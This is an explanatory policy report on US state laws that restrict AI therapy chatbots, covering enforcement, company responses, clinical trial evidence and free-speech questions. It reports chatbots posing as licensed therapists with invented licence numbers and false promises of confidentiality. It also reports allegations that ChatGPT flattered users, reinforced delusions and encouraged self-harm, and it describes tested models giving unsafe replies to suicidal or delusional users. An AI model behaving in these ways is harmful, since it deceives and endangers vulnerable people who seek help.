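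The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has described chatbots that impersonate licensed therapists, give made-up licence numbers and falsely promise confidentiality. A made-up licence number is very hard to defend as fiction because it gives the user reason to believe the licence exists. The false promise could break Colorado's separate rule on confidentiality.

The states also differ on whom they can pursue when a user created the character. The Illinois ban applies to individuals as well as companies, so it could cover both the user who wrote the "Therapist" character and the app that hosts it. Vermont's ban applies only to a "corporation or entity", which probably excludes the user. It is also unclear whether Vermont's ban covers the app, because a character that only comforts people may never make the "therapeutic decisions" that the state's definition requires.

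Rhode Island's therapy law sets no fine for offering a chatbot character named "Therapist", but the state's separate act on AI companions will require certain safeguards from 1 January 2027. Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins (2026), in *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*, explain that companies must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also remind users at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. A company that fails to do so may owe up to $15,000 a day.

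General-purpose chatbots may fall outside the companion act, which exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

### Exercises for everyday stress

Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that the Illinois act does not ban wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm. The act's self-help exemption supports this reading, at least for apps that do not purport to offer therapy. Rhode Island has the same exemption, and Colorado's list of wellness tools includes breathing exercises and mood monitoring.

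In Nevada, the difficulty is the word "prevention". A company that sells exercises for stress can argue that stress is not a disorder. But if it tells insurers that the app will reduce cases of depression, the state could use that claim as evidence that the company programmed the app to prevent a mental illness.

Vermont has no self-help exemption, so whether its law covers a self-help app may depend on how the app chooses its exercises. An app that moves a user from breathing exercises to a course on negative thoughts based on her mood diary might be making a decision about her treatment, while one that gives everyone the same ten exercises in the same order is not.

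According to Orrick's summary, Maine's ban covers therapy services offered through an internet-based AI system. A company can argue that stress exercises are not therapy, but this argument is less convincing if the app adjusts the exercises to a user's symptoms.

### An app that the FDA has authorised

Neither Illinois nor Nevada exempts FDA-authorised products, but their laws cover different products. Nevada regulates only AI systems, so an app that delivers the same fixed lessons to every patient is probably outside its law, while one that uses a language model to treat depression violates it. Illinois forbids therapy by any means unless a licensed professional conducts it, so both apps are at risk there.

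In Illinois, the best argument for the maker of a prescription app is that the ban covers only services offered "to the public", while the app goes only to patients whose doctors prescribe it. The state could reply that patients are members of the public and that a doctor who prescribes an app does not conduct the therapy. The state's reading fits the law's wording better, though legislators probably did not intend to ban treatments that doctors prescribe.

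Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist whose lab runs the Therabot trials, pointed out that Illinois had no clear pathway for a developer to show that an app is safe and effective (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). FDA review would be an obvious one. Shastri also reported that an FDA advisory committee was due to meet in November 2025 to examine mental health devices that use generative AI.

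Vermont does recognise FDA decisions. The final text of the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) puts the ban on companies in one subsection and the permission for authorised software in another, which protects a "mental health professional" who uses it. Read literally, the law lets a psychiatrist prescribe the app but bars the company from offering it. A court would probably read the two subsections together, because permission to prescribe an app is useless if nobody may supply it.

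### AI notes of a therapy session

All seven states let therapists use AI to write session notes, on different conditions.

Nevada probably allows therapists to use AI to draft session notes. The state's list of permitted tasks includes "organizing, tracking and managing" notes but not writing them. However, the Nevada Legislature also told therapists to check anything that AI has "compiled, summarized, analyzed or generated" for those tasks.

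Vermont requires professionals to review and approve "any mental health services", but a note about a session may not count as one, so a therapist who signs an AI-written note without reading it may comply with this law. A licensing board could still object under ordinary professional standards.

Grady and colleagues read Rhode Island's consent rule as covering AI in recorded sessions generally, not only AI companions. The rule's text does not clearly support that reading, but asking for consent takes a therapist little effort. They also report that a separate act, in force since 22 June 2026, requires health care providers to notify patients when AI documents a visit and to review the result for accuracy.

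A clinic that treats people by video in several of these states could use one procedure for everyone. It would tell each client in writing what the AI does, how the software company stores recordings, when it deletes them and whether it trains AI on them. The clinic would ask each client to sign, keep treating those who refused, and have a therapist check every note. This would satisfy the specific conditions on note-taking in all seven states, except that a clinic in Illinois would also need software that does not comment on how a client seemed to feel.

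### How companies responded

Slingshot AI withdrew its app, Ash, from Illinois almost immediately. The company marketed Ash as the "first AI designed for therapy", with a disclaimer that it did not replace a therapist. Axios reported that in August 2025, people in Illinois who tried to set up a profile saw a message that the state was still working out its policy on services like Ash. The disclaimer would probably not have protected the company, because the self-help exemption does not cover products that purport to offer therapy, and Slingshot's slogan presented Ash as one.

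By October the message was more combative. Shastri reported that Slingshot now asked users to email their legislators and blamed "misguided legislation" for shutting out Ash and similar apps. The company argued that the chatbots legislators had meant to control remained unregulated and could still cause harm. Slingshot has a commercial interest in this argument, but part of it is right, because the act probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots.

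Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois and changed its wording. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that the company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist. It adopted the term after users wrote it in reviews, because the word helped people find the app in searches. In September 2025 the company dropped "Your empathetic AI counselor" from its website and began calling the panda a "chatbot for self care". Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy" and said "we're not diagnosing".

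That last point is a weak defence in Illinois, where therapy includes any service to improve mental health. The new wording helps more, because Earkick can now claim the self-help exemption. It also removes the word "counselor", which Nevada forbids AI providers to use for their systems and which would be risky in Tennessee. But Nevada also bans AI that a company has specifically programmed to provide care. That ban depends on how the software is programmed, and Shastri describes only a change in Earkick's language.

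Shastri reported that other apps made no changes while they waited for more legal clarity. These accounts date from 2025, before five of the seven laws existed, and Slingshot and Earkick may have changed their approach since. Before Colorado's bill passed, SonderMind worked with the sponsors on an exemption for tools like its own.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Google and the other large providers have not blocked users or changed their chatbots because of the seven laws. They had little reason to, since most of the laws probably do not cover general-purpose chatbots. They have been more active on other bills. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

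### Enforcement under the seven laws

A web search found no fines or complaints under the Illinois act. For the other six states, the best available evidence is *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a list of chatbot cases compiled by Moen, who works for the maker of a mental health app. Moen searched federal court dockets and attorneys general's websites for cases up to 25 October 2026. His overview includes suits over deaths and injuries, a bankruptcy and state actions against OpenAI, but no case under any of the seven laws.

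A state may still have acted. Moen's method could miss a private lawsuit in a Tennessee or Vermont state court, or a complaint to a licensing board. Five of the laws were less than six months old in early December 2026, and an investigation can easily take longer than that.

In Illinois, enforcement depends on complaints. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's licensing department, told the Daily Herald that his staff would use their existing process for reports about licensed and unlicensed professionals. Users who like an app have no reason to report it, and those it has harmed may not know the law exists. Therapists and their associations are more likely to complain, because they know the law and compete with the apps. Ash would have been an obvious target, but Slingshot had already withdrawn it.

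The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which Treto heads, announced that it would fine every confirmed violation (IDFPR, 2025). The act requires anyone found in violation to pay a penalty, but it sets no minimum, so the department could fine a small company only a token amount for a first mistake.

Official guidance is scarce. Treto declined to discuss specific examples and said only that he would look at "the letter of the law". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether companies could comply by adding disclaimers to their websites, or whether any chatbot that describes itself as a therapist would face penalties. The Illinois act does not make a disclaimer a defence, but a disclaimer could still help a company show that its product does not purport to offer therapy.

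The Nevada education department's April 2026 memo is the clearest official document, but it covers only school staff. NASW-NV, a professional association, has published guidance on the rest of the Nevada law and lists chatbots posing as therapists among the prohibited products, but its opinion does not bind the state. In Vermont, the advisory council's report on therapists' use of AI is due in January 2027.

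### Cases under older laws

States have acted more visibly under laws they already had. Pennsylvania, which is not one of the seven states, sued Character.AI over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). The case could help settle whether a company practises a licensed profession when its software talks to users. If Pennsylvania wins, other states will have a stronger argument that they can act against AI therapists without special laws. A loss would strengthen the case for laws like the one in Illinois.

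Character.AI's finances may limit what any state can recover. Moen reports that the company is in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a business to reorganise its debts. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its regulations against a bankrupt company, but it must generally join the other creditors to collect money. An order to change the chatbots could therefore be worth more to a state than a fine.

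The largest state action concerns a general-purpose chatbot. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection law. None of the eight states has any of the seven therapy laws. Idaho and Nebraska have companion chatbot laws that restrict similar claims, but these do not take effect until 2027.

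The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about these risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings.

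These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray ChatGPT. Its spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and model protections suited to a user's age, and the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. Most of these measures are for children, and they do not address the claim that ChatGPT reinforces delusions in adults.

The eight states can challenge conversations that the therapy laws mostly do not cover, because their suits do not depend on whether ChatGPT provides therapy or claims to be a therapist. But they have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive, whereas in Maine offering AI therapy without a professional is an unfair practice in itself. The eight states seek civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some of the demands go well beyond mental health and would restrict the development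 of self-improving AI unless the developer can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over its social media products. The comparison with Meta may still worry OpenAI, since Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the new suits, according to Levy. Florida had sued OpenAI on its own in June 2026, British Columbia followed in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

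According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026. Families had settled cases against Character.AI, but a settlement does not establish what the law requires.

### Out-of-state companies, location checks and private chats

Many app makers have no office in the states whose laws they may be breaking. A state's courts can usually still hear a case against a company that deliberately sells to people there, such as a Californian business selling subscriptions in Illinois. Collecting a fine may be harder. An IDFPR order has the force of an Illinois court judgment, but states do not always enforce penalties owed to another state's government. A foreign developer with no American assets might not pay.

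To comply, companies must also work out where their users are. Nevada's ban covers AI that a company makes available to "a person in this State", so it protects a tourist in Las Vegas as well as a resident. A company can estimate location from an IP address, a phone's location service or a billing address, but these may indicate different places.

An app's location check can miss people who use it in Illinois. If a woman lives in Indiana and works in Chicago, her bank card suggests Indiana, while her phone at lunchtime suggests Illinois. If the app checks her location only when she sets up a profile, she can do that at home and then use the app at work. Anyone in Illinois can also appear to be elsewhere by using a virtual private network, which routes internet traffic through another place. The Illinois and Nevada acts do not specify how thorough a check must be. A regulator would probably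 be lenient with a company that made a serious effort, but neither act guarantees that.

Violations can also be hard to prove. An investigator can save a copy of an advertisement, but a harmful conversation takes place in private. If the investigator opens an account and asks the same questions, the model may answer differently, or the company may have updated it. A user's screenshot may omit an earlier message in which she told the chatbot to play a therapist. The company's logs would help, but the Illinois, Nevada and Vermont acts do not require companies to keep them. A user who confided suicidal thoughts may also not want a state agency to read the conversation.

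Rules about how a company built or sold its product are easier to enforce than rules about what a chatbot told one person. Nevada could look for the instructions that a company gave its model, and an instruction to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy would be strong evidence even without a transcript of a conversation. Vermont's attorney general has a harder task, because showing that a chatbot made a "final clinical determination" about somebody's treatment will usually require the transcript.

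## Evidence on benefits, harms and access to care

Therapy chatbots seem to reduce depression a little over a few weeks, but the evidence that they help with anxiety is weaker. In tests, chatbots have given dangerous replies to people who appeared suicidal or delusional. Several young people have died by suicide after conversations with companion or general-purpose chatbots. Little is known about how often chatbots help or harm people in ordinary use.

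The value of a ban also depends on what people do when they cannot use a therapy app. Some might see a therapist, while others would use ChatGPT or get no help.

### The Therabot trial

In March 2025, Dartmouth College researchers published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that used generative AI. The chatbot, Therabot, composed its own replies, whereas many older therapy chatbots choose from replies written in advance. The team trained Therabot on example conversations based on established methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

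The trial enrolled 210 people who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users to talk about how they felt for four weeks, and for the next four weeks they could still start conversations themselves. They used it for about six hours on average, and almost three-quarters were receiving no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

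Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among those with generalised anxiety. Concerns about body image and weight fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages describe change within the Therabot group. If people on the waiting list also improved, the benefit of Therabot was smaller than these figures.

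The Therabot trial had safeguards that an ordinary app may lack. The team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, as Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, a Stanford-led critique of chatbots as therapists. A second AI model checked whether users were in crisis, and clinicians read every message Therabot sent.

During a study of the chatbot Therabot, staff had to step in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and correct the chatbot 13 times when it tried to give medical advice, according to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post on the website of a company with a commercial interest in therapist-led tools. That is about one intervention for every four users, though some users may have needed several. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI was "ready to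 operate fully autonomously in mental health".

The trial therefore supports a safety standard that requires screening and human monitoring. It is equally poor evidence for selling an unmonitored app and for banning monitored apps, as Illinois and Nevada do.

Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the software to market, which gives them a financial interest in its success. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot was in beta testing in July 2026, with several more trials finishing or about to start.

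### Why a waiting list cannot show that a chatbot equals a therapist

Jacobson said Therabot's results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial had no group treated by therapists, so he was comparing its results with those of other studies, whose patients may have been more or less ill.

People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, so many would improve without treatment. Researchers can subtract this improvement by comparing the treated group with a waiting-list group, because it happens in both.

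Suppose depression scores fall by six points among chatbot users and by two points among people on a waiting list, a difference of four points. The trial cannot show whether a therapist's patients would have improved by four points more than the waiting list, or by eight. Nor can it show how much of the chatbot group's four points came from the therapy itself and how much from daily attention or the expectation of getting better. People on a waiting list may also do worse than they otherwise would, because they are disappointed or delay seeking other help.

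To show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, researchers have to randomly assign some people to a therapist and decide in advance how much worse the chatbot could do and still count as equally good.

In a London trial, researchers gave an app called Wysa to some patients who were waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. After 12 weeks, the average change in depression scores was 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, according to *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*. If the trial had had no comparison group, readers might have attributed the whole change to the app. The trial randomised only 76 people and lost 30 of them, so it cannot rule out a real benefit.

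### Trials against group therapy and ChatGPT

A few trials have compared chatbots with care led by people. The largest assigned 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved modestly more than both other groups in anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction. Their depression improved more than that of students on the waiting list, but not more than that of students in group therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group dropped out by the three-month follow-up, and that Kai did not help with symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

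This result is hard to reconcile with the view that only a human can provide useful mental health support. But the study compared Kai with group therapy rather than individual therapy, and its participants were distressed students, for whom a mistake is less dangerous than for some other patients. The investigators saw Kai as an addition to care or an early form of help.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 977 students. The two papers share a lead author and a three-group design, so they may describe many of the same students and should not count as independent confirmation.

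An earlier trial found that four weeks with Woebot, an older chatbot, reduced depression about as much as a clinician-led CBT group. But *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, which reviewed the trial, found no effect size or significance test for that comparison.

The most relevant comparison for the state laws is between a therapy app and ChatGPT, because most of the laws restrict therapy apps but probably not ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to the therapy app ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no chatbot. The ChatMind group was to complete nine structured sessions over three weeks, and the ChatGPT group was to have nine conversations about whatever was bothering them.

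Both chatbots reduced depression on a standard 27-point questionnaire. Scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. Patients generally notice a difference only when scores change by about 3.3 points, so both effects were small. Neither chatbot significantly reduced anxiety.

The trial found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for depression ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. Even the differences at either end of that range would be too small for patients to notice. The interval is stronger evidence than the lack of significance alone, which a small trial could find even if the chatbots' effects differed noticeably.

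The trial had serious weaknesses. At least a third of each group missed the final survey, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers recruited partly through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and they excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. They reported no safety incidents, but a trial of this size and length would probably miss rare ones.

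The result gives some support to critics of Nevada's law. If a therapy app and ChatGPT have much the same effect on mildly distressed adults, a rule that bans one and allows the other needs a different justification, such as preventing false claims.

### What the trials show together

Meta-analyses combine the results of many trials. They usually express the effect as a fraction of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means chatbot users had fewer symptoms than the comparison group.

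Four meta-analyses from 2026 cover different sets of chatbots:

- Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled trials of chatbots that use CBT, and more than half of these followed fixed rules.
- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, also studied CBT chatbots, but only two of theirs were generative.
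- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* looked at AI chatbots of several types.
- The fourth, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covered only generative AI. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises it.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Effect on depression (95% confidence interval) | Effect on anxiety (95% confidence interval) |
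|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40) | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 11 | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Depression only |
| Generative AI only, summarised by Yesil | 20 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |

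The last row is the most relevant to the new laws because legislators were mainly worried about chatbots that compose their own replies. An effect of 0.21 means that about 58% of chatbot users end up with fewer symptoms than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. With a more cautious statistical method, this small effect was not clearly different from zero.

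The underlying trials are also weak. Of the 20 generative AI trials, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed people for more than three months, and most provided little information about safety. People in these trials usually know whether they are using a chatbot, and they rate their own symptoms, so hope or politeness can affect the scores.

The benefits may also fade. Gong and colleagues found that the effect on depression shrank to 0.32 at follow-up and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a separate study in which a year of access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers.

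Generative AI has no clear advantage over older software in these figures. Gong and colleagues found nearly the same effect on depression for chatbots that follow fixed rules (0.59) as for those that use AI (0.52). A chatbot limited to prewritten replies can misjudge a user, but it cannot invent a dangerous answer. That is a good reason for a safety standard to treat the two kinds differently. Utah does so by excluding apps that only play scripted exercises, while the Illinois ban does not distinguish between them.

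Many chatbots have never been through a clinical trial. *Cloze* (2026) cites a review of 160 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Only 16% of the review's studies of chatbots based on large language models tested whether the chatbots worked clinically. This figure is a share of studies, not of products on sale, and it predates the trials of 2025 and 2026.

The trials support limits on what companies may claim. A company could accurately advertise that an app may slightly reduce mild depression for a few weeks, but claiming that it is "as good as a therapist" would go well beyond the evidence. The trials do not support a ban on the ground that chatbots never help, though legislators could still decide that such a small benefit is not worth the risk.

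### Tests of dangerous replies

Moore and colleagues tested how AI models respond to signs of serious mental illness. They used GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and several versions of Meta's Llama. To help the models perform as well as possible, they gave them instructions drawn from professional therapy guidelines.

One experiment tested AI models for stigma. The researchers described fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday worries, then asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person or expected the person to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Neither did so for people with everyday worries.

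It is hard to know what these answers mean for users, and the paper acknowledges that survey answers may not match behaviour. Questions about choosing a colleague describe a situation that chatbots never face, and a chatbot that gives a prejudiced answer may still respond kindly to a user with schizophrenia.

In the other experiment, which is more directly relevant, a psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages that showed signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One was the question about tall bridges that Kuhn later cited in Maine. In another, the user claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was acting normally. None of the models gave an appropriate reply, which would have told the user that they were probably alive.

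GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for sixteen human therapists who answered the same messages. The models did well on mania, scored about 80% on suicidal thoughts and did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately about 45% of the time.

The researchers also tested five chatbots that people could use for therapy, including "Therapist" characters on Character.AI and in the store for customised versions of ChatGPT. The five responded appropriately only about half the time, significantly worse than GPT-4o. Noni, the chatbot of the support platform 7 Cups, scored lowest, at about 40%. It told the user who claimed to be dead that they seemed to have "difficult feelings after passing away". Each chatbot answered only ten messages, so the ranking among them is unreliable.

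The researchers chose messages that were likely to expose failures, and most conversations contain nothing like them, so these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The methamphetamine story that Illinois officials cited has the same limitation, because it probably comes from a University of California, Berkeley, study with invented users that the Daily Herald described. Such tests show that a failure is possible, which is reason enough to test products before release.

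The results are also old, because the paper limits its conclusions to models similar to those of April 2025, which companies have since replaced. The therapy instructions greatly improved the models' replies, so developers could fix at least some of the failures. This supports a safety standard more than a permanent ban, because a standard would allow products that meet it.

Moore and colleagues also argue that a good relationship between therapist and client may need a human being with an identity and something at stake. If so, a ban would make sense however well chatbots performed. But Therabot's users reported a bond similar to the one patients report with human therapists. People can apparently feel that bond with software that has nothing at stake, though these reports do not show whether it is good for them over several years.

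More recent work covers a wider range of tasks but often uses old models:

- In August 2026, Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reported that chatbots showed strong empathy in live sessions but had trouble adapting CBT techniques to the individual. This fits badly with the common view that empathy is what a machine will always lack.
- Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Only seven followed live use or interviews as they happened, and 37 relied on invented cases. They concluded that the evidence did not support routine unsupervised use for therapy or crisis response.
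- SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a test in which doctors rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers to medical questions as unsafe, compared with 5% of Claude's. The questions concerned general medicine, so the figures may not apply to mental health.

Peer review and clinical trials take longer than developing a new model. The test of medical questions was published in February 2026 but used GPT-4o, as did the ChatGPT trial published that April. To learn how safe the chatbots of December 2026 are, legislators would do better to require companies to test each new version and publish the results than to wait for journal articles.

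### Deaths and allegations

Two deaths have shaped much of the debate. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after talking with ChatGPT for months. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, and Raine's father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate committee in September 2025, Stateline reported in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*. Garcia said that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son. Matthew Raine said his family was convinced that Adam's death was avoidable.

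The deaths and the conversations took place, but companies dispute families' allegations that the chatbots caused the deaths. No court had found a chatbot company liable by late October 2026. A person who is already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which makes such cases difficult but does not excuse a company whose product made things worse.

The number of deaths alone is not enough to calculate the rate at which chatbots cause them. Researchers would also need to know how many suicidal people talk to chatbots and what would have happened to them otherwise. Some would have died anyway, and some may be alive because of a chatbot. In a survey of more than a thousand Replika users, cited by Moore and colleagues, some said the companion app had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. This benefit is also unproven, because users cannot know what they would have done without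 the app.

According to SmarterArticles, an August 2026 review of 119 papers identified 22 types of harm from chatbots. The review found that it was still unclear how often chatbots invent facts, show bias or flatter users, or how much this affects people.

Setzer used a companion chatbot and Raine a general-purpose one, neither of which was built for therapy. Their deaths are therefore weak evidence for a ban on therapy apps, though supporters of such bans have cited Setzer's death.

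They are better evidence for rules against flattery and for crisis procedures like those California and New York require of companion chatbots. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association (APA) told Stateline that chatbots that agree with everything children say create "a false sense of intimacy and trust". A disclosure rule would do little about this, because a child can know he is talking to software and still depend on it.

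OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had worked with mental health experts to teach its model to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards professional care. The company's account does not show how often the model succeeds.

### How many people use chatbots, and how many cannot find a therapist

Rousmaniere and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, surveyed US adults who used AI models and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used the models for mental health support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received replies that were dismissive, wrong, offensive or otherwise bad. These figures do not apply to the whole population, because the survey left out people who never use AI. They also depend on users noticing bad replies, and a person with a delusion may be pleased when a chatbot agrees with it.

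A Character.AI character called "Licensed CBT Therapist", which as an AI cannot hold a licence, had nearly 20 million chats by early 2025. One person can start many chats, so the number of users was probably much smaller, though still large.

Moore and colleagues report that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, and that the rest often go without because of cost, stigma or a lack of services. Michigan Public (2025) reports an estimate of one mental health clinician for every 340 people in the US. Jacobson has said that there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If both ratios counted the same clinicians, there would be more patients than people in the US. Jacobson may be counting only clinicians who can take new patients or who provide a certain kind of care.

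A shortage of therapists is only one reason people go without mental health care. Kuta and colleagues cite research showing that many people with mental illness see little need for treatment, want to handle their problems alone or feel too busy. An app may reach some of these people when a clinic could not, and a ban will not send all of them to a therapist.

The shortage of clinicians is a reason to want cheap alternatives, but it does not show that any particular chatbot works as one. It also makes bad advice from a chatbot more serious, because the user may have no clinician to correct it.

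### Whether bans leave people with worse chatbots

Critics argue that bans remove apps built for mental health and leave people with chatbots that weren't designed for that purpose. Slingshot, the maker of Ash, made this argument when it withdrew from Illinois. Reason Foundation argues that Nevada gave up all the potential benefits of AI therapy to avoid harms that better software might prevent.

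Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute criticises professional licensing more broadly. He told the Daily Herald that about a quarter of US jobs are subject to licensing, so the law reserves a large part of the economy for humans. He argues that it will be hard for any AI service to operate legally, but he did not discuss what users would do instead.

The critics are right about the laws' present effect only if people who lose a therapy app turn to a general-purpose chatbot and that chatbot is worse for them. The first condition is plausible. Vaile Wright of the APA told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support, which she called "a very human thing to do". But nobody knows how many former Ash users in Illinois moved to ChatGPT, found a therapist or did neither.

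The second condition has less support. ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, and GPT-4o responded more safely than the five therapy chatbots that Moore and colleagues tested. Neither study included Ash or Therabot, which may be better. Still, labeling an app as a therapy product is not evidence that it is safer than ChatGPT.

The critics have a better case about future products. Careful testing is expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for it if the law forbids the product regardless of the results. Jacobson told Newsday (2025) that the traditional system is "really failing folks" and that the status quo is not the answer. He also said larger studies must show whether Therabot works for large numbers of people, and the field should move much more cautiously.

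In its reply, the APA accepted part of this argument. Wright said that chatbots could meet a real need if their makers based them on science, involved experts and had humans monitor them, but added, "That's not what's on the commercial market currently." She called for federal rules that might limit addictive design and how companies market chatbots, and require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a medical provider and to track and report suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that met these safety and disclosure rules could stay on sale.

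The social workers' association, which promoted the bans in Illinois and Nevada, takes a harder line. Its lobbyist Kyle Hillman agreed that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but told Newsday that it was "such a privileged position" to offer people with serious problems a bot because of a workforce shortage. His worry is reasonable, because insurers might steer poor patients towards software to save money. But a ban does not by itself give those patients a therapist.

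The evidence suggests that the law should treat Hillman's two groups differently. Most of the trials with good results involved people with mild or moderate problems, and the Therabot team excluded those at greatest risk. The worst replies in the tests concerned delusions. A safety standard could let apps help people with mild depression and require the apps to refer people in crisis to a human, whereas a ban on offering therapy removes the app for both groups.

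Illinois and Nevada could provide direct evidence, since their laws have been in force for more than a year. Researchers could compare people with depression there and in neighbouring states, before and after the laws took effect. They would need to ask which chatbots people used, whether they saw a therapist and how their symptoms changed. App downloads alone would not be enough, because fewer downloads of Ash could mean either that people had found better care or that they had given up looking for it.

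## Free speech and federal authority over the state laws

A chatbot can treat people only with words, and the First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech. A company that wants to offer AI therapy in Illinois could therefore ask a federal court to block the state's ban. Federal law could also override the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Nobody is known to have challenged any of the seven laws on either ground, but a March 2026 Supreme Court decision made a free speech challenge more likely to succeed.

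### The ruling in Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. In 2019 the state banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy with minors, which it defined as any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counsellor who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of her licence. Chiles accepted that Colorado could ban physical methods and objected only to the limits on her conversations. On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in her favour by 8 votes to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

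The lower courts had treated counselling as professional conduct that happens to involve speech, under which Colorado needed only a rational reason for its law. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected this view. He reasoned that Chiles did nothing but speak, so the law regulated speech when the state applied it to her, and calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. He compared her to a man whom California had prosecuted for disturbing the peace, and whose only "conduct" was displaying an obscene slogan against the draft on his jacket.

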